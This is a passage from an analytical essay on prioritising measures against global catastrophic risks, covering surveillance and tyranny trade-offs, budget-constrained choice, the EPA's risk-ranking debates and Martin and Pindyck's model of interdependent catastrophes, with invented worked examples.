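The second proposal is to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism produces many such people, some of them its own victims. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. If he is right, intrusive surveillance could radicalise more people, which would seem to justify still more surveillance. However, a novel isn't evidence of how often this happens.

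Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, whereas in the simple model of the previous sections, halving the share of people who try would halve the risk. Both can be right, because the effect depends on how often people try. If there is one attempt a century, halving that rate prevents about half of the disasters. If there are ten attempts a year and any one would be enough, cutting them to five still leads to disaster. Bostrom doesn't know how many attackers a future black ball would require, and his guess spans several powers of ten. Halving the residual makes a difference only if the true number falls within a narrow part of that range. Reducing the number of would-be attackers therefore does the most good while the technology is still hard to use.

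### Adding tyranny to the decision rule

The expected-loss rule can include liberty if it counts tyranny as a possible harm:

Preventive action is warranted if it reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by more than its own cost plus the increase it causes in the expected loss from lasting tyranny. Each change in expected loss is the change in the outcome's probability multiplied by the loss if it happens.

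The last term can be negative, because preventing a catastrophe also prevents any tyranny that would have followed it. Suppose the decision-maker in the standing example considers lasting tyranny ten times as bad as the event that kills 100 million people. Her programme's expected benefit exceeded its cost by only $190 million a year. Leaving aside the 2009 argument, a rise of about 1 in 50 million in the yearly chance of tyranny would outweigh that surplus.

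The 2009 argument is a strong reason for prevention only if catastrophes quite often lead to permanent tyranny, or if permanent tyranny is much worse than she assumes. If one such catastrophe in ten led to lasting tyranny, preventing that would be worth another $10.2 billion a year and would double the programme's benefit. If only one in a thousand did, as in the invented chain above, the benefit would rise by 1%.

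Nobody can measure a change of 1 in 50 million, so the verdicts below are rough judgements. They are based on who is watched under each preventive measure and how useful it would be to a government that wanted to suppress its opponents, which are easier to assess.

| Measure | Whom or what it watches | Usefulness against opponents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Genetic sequences and their buyers | Very low | Passes if it is cheap and works |
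| Testing wastewater for new pathogens | Pooled samples | Very low | Passes if it is cheap and works |
| Background checks in high-risk laboratories | Their staff | Low, though officials could exclude critics | Probably passes, with a right of appeal |
| Banning a line of research | Scientists in one field | Low if the ban is narrow | Depends mainly on the benefits lost |
| Bulk monitoring of communications | Almost everyone | High | Fails without good evidence that it works |
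| Detention on weak suspicion | Anyone officials distrust | Very high | Fails outside an extreme emergency |
| Universal monitoring, even on standby | Everyone | Nearly total | Fails unless the world is known to be vulnerable |

In the standing example, universal monitoring would cost more than its expected benefit, even ignoring the loss of liberty. If it removed the whole risk, the expected benefit would be about $51 billion a year, against a cost of $1.1 trillion. If the decision-maker were certain of the higher figure, the benefit would be $1 trillion, still slightly less than the cost without the savings on crime.

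The result would be different in a world that really was vulnerable. Suppose there were a 10% chance each year of an event that killed 15% of humanity. Preventing it would be worth $1,200 trillion a year, and the monitoring would be justified unless it raised the yearly chance of lasting tyranny by about 12 percentage points. Bostrom's conclusion follows in such a world, but nobody has shown that we live in one. A standby system would bring the risk of tyranny at once in exchange for protection that people might never need. His best reply is that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic. This is the same as the 2009 argument, and it also depends on how likely the panic is to produce a permanent system.

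### Ethical truths that nobody has learned yet

The blogger closes by arguing that liberty should also be protected because a future generation might discover an absolute ethical truth, if one exists. Living by that truth might be ethically better than any way of life known today. Extinction would end the search for it, and so might a regime that forbade open inquiry.

This is a form of option value, and it doesn't require an absolute truth, only that some present moral beliefs are mistaken, as earlier beliefs about slavery were, and that people can find the mistakes by arguing and by trying other ways of living. Bostrom similarly worries that a world government captured by a pernicious ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better system.

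The blogger calls this possible truth an "unknowable", and no one can quantify its value. That value is a reason to avoid both catastrophe and oppressive ways of preventing one, so it can't decide between them in general. It is more useful for choosing among preventive measures. It is a strong reason against monitoring that makes people afraid to voice unpopular ideas, but hardly a reason against keeping the recipe for a pathogen secret, since moral inquiry doesn't need the recipe.

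## Choosing between measures against several risks

A government that faces several risks with one budget may have to turn down a measure that is worth its cost because another would do more good with the same money. Money spent on screening DNA orders, for example, can't also be spent on respirators.

Suppose the decision-maker in the standing example has only $10 billion a year. She can spend it on the preventive programme or on a programme that would prevent a fifth of deaths from natural pandemics. In the earlier example, those pandemics cause 10,000 expected deaths a year, so the pandemic programme would save an expected 2,000 lives a year, compared with 1,019 for the preventive programme. Both pass the expected-loss rule, but she should fund the pandemic programme. To choose prevention, she would need about 10% credence in the higher figure, twice what she has.

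### Filling a limited budget

Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, propose putting all the global catastrophic risks, and the measures against them, into a single analysis. They argue that what counts is the opportunity to reduce a risk, not the risk itself. A large risk may offer a poor opportunity because the available measures barely affect it or cost too much. They score each measure with a formula:

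expected cost-effectiveness = (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *X* ÷ *C*,

where *P*₀ is the chance of a global catastrophe without the measure, *P*₁ is the chance with it, *X* is the severity of the catastrophe and *C* is the cost of the measure. If *X* is the same for every catastrophe, it cancels when analysts compare two measures, so they don't have to put a price on the end of civilisation. Baum and Barrett accept that this ignores real differences in severity. With *X* cancelled, cutting the chance of 100 million deaths by one in a million scores the same as cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million, although extinction would kill about 80 times as many people. Analysts who compare such different events need to keep *X* in.

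A budget turns the choice into a knapsack problem, named after a traveller who wants the most valuable set of items that will fit in one bag. Take three invented measures and a budget of 10:

| Measure | Risk it addresses | Cost | Loss averted | Loss averted per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The largest | 6 | 12 | 2.0 |
| B | A smaller one | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| C | Another smaller one | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |

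An official who starts with either the largest risk or the best value for money buys A. The remaining 4 units are not enough for another measure, so the total loss averted is 12. Buying B and C instead uses the whole budget and averts 18.

Ranking by loss averted per dollar fails here because the official cannot buy part of a measure. If the official could buy four-fifths of B, then A and that part of B would avert 19.2. A budget of 11 units instead of 10 would also change the best choice, to A and either B or C, which would avert 21. When an official chooses among hundreds of small measures, little money is left over, so the ranking works almost perfectly.

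Many real measures have a minimum useful size. Shifrin's *Not by Risk Alone*, a law-journal note on American environmental research, describes a request of $11.3 million for research on preventing pollution, which was less than the cost of cleaning up one failed recycling plant. The note points out that a programme too small to produce results wastes its money, and that equal cuts to every programme can push some of them below that size. If A, B and C each need full funding to work, an official who funds each at five-eighths of its cost spends the whole budget without averting any harm.

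### The dispute over putting the worst first

American environmental officials argued for a long time about what ranking risks is useful for. The argument began with *Unfinished Business* (1987), in which the US Environmental Protection Agency compared 31 environmental problems by the risk that remained under existing controls. According to Davies, in *Comparing Environmental Risks*, no government agency had produced such a report before.

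In *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, Morgenstern (1987), who directed the agency's policy analysis office, describes how about 75 managers and experts spent nine months ranking environmental problems. They filled large gaps in the data with their own judgement. They made separate rankings for cancer, other illnesses, ecological damage, and effects such as poor visibility and damaged materials. No problem ranked high on all four lists or low on all four, so the worst problem depended on the kind of harm considered.

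The agency was putting little effort into some large risks, including indoor radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses), and a great deal into hazardous waste sites, which the experts ranked medium or low. Its priorities were closer to public opinion than to the experts' estimates. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, attributed this partly to the dozen or so environmental laws, which gave the agency little freedom to set priorities across problems.

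Morgenstern was more careful than the many readers who concluded that money should move from waste to radon. Some risks, such as industrial pollution of rivers, looked small because the agency had spent so much on controlling them, and they might grow if it stopped. The experts had also left out how much each risk could be reduced and at what cost. Without that information, Morgenstern wrote, the agency could not be certain that moving money towards the larger risks would be an improvement.

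Radon shows how much this omission matters. *Worst Things First?* (Finkel and Golding, 1994), a book from a conference on the dispute, repeats a magazine's comparison. The United States was spending at least $6 billion a year on waste sites that caused perhaps 500 cancer deaths a year, and about $100 million on radon, which may have caused 20,000. That is $12 million per victim of waste and $5,000 per victim of radon. But these figures divide current spending by current deaths, so they don't show how many lives another dollar would save. If another $100 million would prevent 20 deaths from waste but only 10 from radon, perhaps because few homeowners would act on a warning, the money would do more good at the waste sites, even if radon kills 40 times as many people.

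In the book's opening chapter, Finkel distinguishes a "hard" and a "soft" version of the method. In the hard version, experts estimate deaths and other measurable harms, estimate what it would cost to reduce them, and recommend whatever gives the largest reduction for the money. In the soft version, the public takes part from the start, and the ranking also reflects dread, mistrust and who bears the risk. Shifrin similarly objects that ranking by severity alone leaves out fairness, scientific uncertainty and how different ways to reduce a risk compare. The soft version suits technologies that threaten liberty, because a count of deaths would miss that harm. But it also lets recent scares influence the ranking more, which was the problem the agency set out to correct.

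The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox raised a more formal objection in 2009. He showed that funding measures from the top of a priority list generally fails to get the most out of a budget when their benefits are uncertain and correlated. For example, suppose a government can afford two of three measures:

- Two kinds of DNA screening would each save 100,000 people if attackers order DNA from a company, and nobody if they make it themselves.
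- Controls on DNA-making machines would save 90,000 people if attackers make their own DNA, and nobody otherwise.

If the two routes are equally likely, each kind of screening saves 50,000 people in expectation and the machine controls save 45,000. Both kinds of screening therefore come first on a priority list, but together they save either 200,000 people or nobody, depending on the route the attackers take. One kind of screening plus the machine controls saves at least 90,000 people on either route. Someone who cares only about the expected number would choose both kinds of screening, which save 100,000 people on average against 95,000 for the mixture. Anyone who would give up 5,000 expected lives to avoid the chance of saving nobody should choose the mixture. A list that scores each measure separately doesn't show that option.

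### What a ranking is good for

These objections don't help an official who has no measures to compare. The case for ranking risks is strongest at that stage, when people have noticed several dangers but nobody has worked out what to do about most of them.

Morgenstern gives two reasons to start with the large, neglected risks. He suspects that each further step against a risk achieves less per dollar than the one before. He also suspects that research, public education and drafting laws are good value for any large risk, even one that ordinary regulation can't reduce. He admits that the agency had not done the analysis to support this. But his guess is reasonable, and acting on it doesn't require knowing in advance which measure will work.

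The two invented risks at the start of the report show why the size of a risk matters when choosing what to research. Risk A caused 1,000,000 expected deaths a year and Risk B 1,000. Suppose a research project has a 1% chance of finding a measure that removes a tenth of Risk A. Its expected value is 1,000 lives saved for each year the measure is in use, minus the measure's cost. A project with the same chance of removing a tenth of Risk B would save one expected life a year, before subtracting costs.

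A ranking also gives people a shared basis for argument. EPA's *Reducing Risk*, which followed in 1990, defends risk as a common language for comparing problems and the options for reducing them. The agency acted on this at least on paper, since GAO reports that its strategic plan of July 1992 made risk reduction the overall goal. For super-empowering technologies, a ranking is most useful when a danger has a plausible mechanism but almost no policy addresses it, as with mirror life in 2024. Once people have designed measures and estimated their costs, they should compare the measures instead.

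### When one project changes the value of another

The budget has been fixed so far, but Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, let society spend as much as it likes. They still find that it should not always avert every catastrophe that seems worth averting. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to be rid of the danger, and the cost by the share it would have to give up.

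Martin and Pindyck's simplest example has two periods and two catastrophes. Each catastrophe is certain to halve consumption in the later period unless it is averted, and averting either one costs 35% of consumption in both periods. They measure welfare in each period as −1 divided by consumption, so a loss hurts more when people are poorer. By this measure, people who face both catastrophes would give up 40% of consumption in both periods to avert one, so each project is worth its cost when judged by itself.

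| | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Averting exactly one of the two risks is best. Averting one lowers present welfare by 0.54 and raises later welfare by 0.92. Averting the other as well would lower present welfare by a further 0.83, because people would already have given up a third of their consumption, and would raise later welfare by only 0.71, because the future would already be less bleak.

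Martin and Pindyck then derive a general rule for catastrophes that can strike repeatedly. Let *w* be the share of consumption that society would pay to avert a catastrophe, and *t* the share it would have to pay. As in the earlier discussion of learning, *g* measures people's aversion to gambling a given percentage of their consumption. For *g* above 1, the benefit and cost in terms of welfare are

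*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1 − *g*) − 1 and *K* = (1 − *t*)^(1 − *g*) − 1.

Society should avert the set of catastrophes with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the *B*s) ÷ (the product of the (1 + *K*)s).

When society averts several catastrophes, the benefits add but the costs multiply. If it has already averted one catastrophe with benefit *B*₁, averting another is worthwhile only if the ratio of that project's benefit to its cost, *B* ÷ *K*, is greater than 1 + *B*₁. A more valuable first project therefore raises the threshold for the next one.

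Society also can't just pick the best project and then look for the next best. In one of their examples, averting a large catastrophe is worth half of consumption and costs a third, while averting either of two smaller ones is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. If society could avert only one, it should choose the large one, which scores 1.33 by the rule. But the best choice overall is to avert only the two smaller ones, which scores 1.41, compared with 1.37 for averting all three.

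Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven catastrophes. The table gives the cost and value of averting each one, as a share of consumption, and whether it belongs to the best set.

| Catastrophe | Cost | Value if *g* = 2 | Avert? | Value if *g* = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
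| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

Averting each of the seven catastrophes is worth more than it costs at both values of *g*, yet society should avert only five if *g* is 2 and four if *g* is 4. Bioterrorism drops out at the higher value even though averting it has become more valuable. Martin and Pindyck assume that a bioterrorist attack happens about once in 25 years and reduces consumption by about 3%, while a climate catastrophe happens once in 250 years and reduces it by 20%. A higher *g* means greater risk aversion, which gives the rare, severe event much more weight, and averting that event increases the benefit that every other measure must offer to be worthwhile.

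They call their inputs speculative, and for terrorism and the virus they rely on subjective estimates. The result also depends on how the model treats costs. The ordinary cost-benefit test would work if averting a catastrophe slowed economic growth instead of taking a fixed share of consumption, though they find that assumption less reasonable. It also works if *g* is exactly 1.

The interdependence matters most for programmes that barely pass. The standing programme's benefit is 1.019 times its cost. If *g* is 2, a small programme would need a benefit of about 1.19 times its cost to pass in a society that had already averted the mega-virus. The standing programme would therefore fail there, assuming the decision-maker estimated its benefit while the virus was still a threat. A programme worth twice its cost would pass easily.

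### Measures and technologies that affect several risks

Some measures reduce more than one risk. Suppose the knapsack example also included a measure D, which costs 5 and averts a loss of 4 from each of three separate risks, or 12 in all. The best purchase would then be D and either B or C, which together avert a loss of 21. But an office responsible for only one of those risks would count only 4 of D's benefit and might reject it. Separate laws and budgets for each danger, like those that constrained the EPA, therefore favour narrow measures over broad ones.

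Baum and Barrett's main example of such a synergy is a more resilient society. Spare capacity in supply chains would help after a war, a pandemic or an asteroid strike, and food stockpiles and local ways of growing food would help survivors if global trade collapsed. Resilience would not help in the few disasters that kill everyone at once, among which Baum and Barrett include a hostile superintelligence. Other measures address a narrower set of risks. For example, protecting electrical equipment from solar storms also protects it from the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, but doesn't help against a virus. Baum and Barrett also cite a proposal for a single treaty on all emerging technologies that threaten a global catastrophe, with common rules for laboratory safety and the oversight of scientific publications.

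Synergies make the sizes of the risks less important, because a measure that reduces two risks is useful whichever is larger. The sizes matter more in a risk-risk trade-off, where a measure reduces one risk but increases another, because whether the measure helps at all depends on how large each risk is. GCRI, the research institute that Baum and Barrett founded, gives the example of nuclear power, which can reduce global warming but increase the risk of nuclear war.

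AI is the most important case because it could affect nearly every other risk on the list. In Baum's dilemma about whether to launch an AGI, the right choice depends on the other dangers humanity would face without it. Baum and Barrett add that if people contained a superintelligence, the result would also depend on who controlled it and what they wanted.

Less powerful AI can pose the same kind of dilemma. Suppose that better models double the chance of the event in the standing example by helping attackers, but also halve deaths in natural pandemics by speeding up vaccines, which saves 5,000 expected lives a year. If the chance of the event is one in a million, doubling it adds 100 expected deaths, and the models save 4,900 lives overall. If the chance is one in a thousand, doubling it adds 100,000 expected deaths, and the models do far more harm than good. On the decision-maker's average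 estimate, the models add 5,095 expected deaths from attacks, so the harm and benefit almost cancel.

She could also accept the models with a safeguard. One that removed nine-tenths of the added danger and kept nine-tenths of the medical benefit would leave a net gain of about 3,990 lives a year on her average estimate. The models would then prevent more deaths than they cause if the chance of the event before the safeguard was below about 1 in 2,200 a year, compared with a threshold of 1 in 20,000 without the safeguard. If the higher estimate of that chance is right, even the safeguarded models would cause more deaths than they prevent.

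AI also makes it harder to list risks. The risk that an attacker uses an AI model to design a pathogen belongs under both AI and engineered pandemics. Counting it twice would exaggerate the total, but the offices responsible for AI and pandemics might each leave it to the other. Morgenstern's colleagues similarly had to decide whether chemicals leaking from a waste site into drinking water were a waste problem, a water problem or both.

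### When the order of the risks changes the decision

A government that can afford every worthwhile measure can judge each measure separately, without ranking the dangers, as long as the measures don't much affect one another's value. The 2009 blogger's question suggests this approach.

The order also doesn't matter when choosing between two measures against the same danger. Baum and Barrett describe a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that must all hold for a disaster to happen. In their model of superintelligence, for instance, someone must build a system that starts to improve itself, and attempts to contain it and to give it safe goals must both fail. As with the three layers of defence, halving the chance of any one condition, given the others, halves the total risk. An analyst can therefore compare work on containment with work on safe goals without knowing how likely the disaster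 is.

Martin and Pindyck prove that if the best set of catastrophes to avert includes a given one, it also includes any other that is worth more to avert and costs less. This holds however many other catastrophes there are.

The sizes of different risks matter when measures against them compete for the same money, but a rough comparison may be enough. If one measure removes a fifth of one risk, and another at the same price removes a tenth of a second risk, the second measure is better only if the second risk is more than twice as large as the first. An analyst who is confident that it is ten times as large doesn't need a more exact figure.

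The decision-maker with $10 billion to spend has no such confidence. Her two programmes cost the same, and each would save a fifth of the expected victims of the risk it addresses, so she should choose the one that addresses the larger risk. Natural pandemics cause 10,000 expected deaths a year, while the invented technology causes either 100 or 100,000, with a 5% chance of the higher figure. On present knowledge, the pandemic programme is better. If she could learn through research which figure is right, she would switch to prevention if it were the higher one, and would save an expected 2,900 lives a year instead of 2,000.
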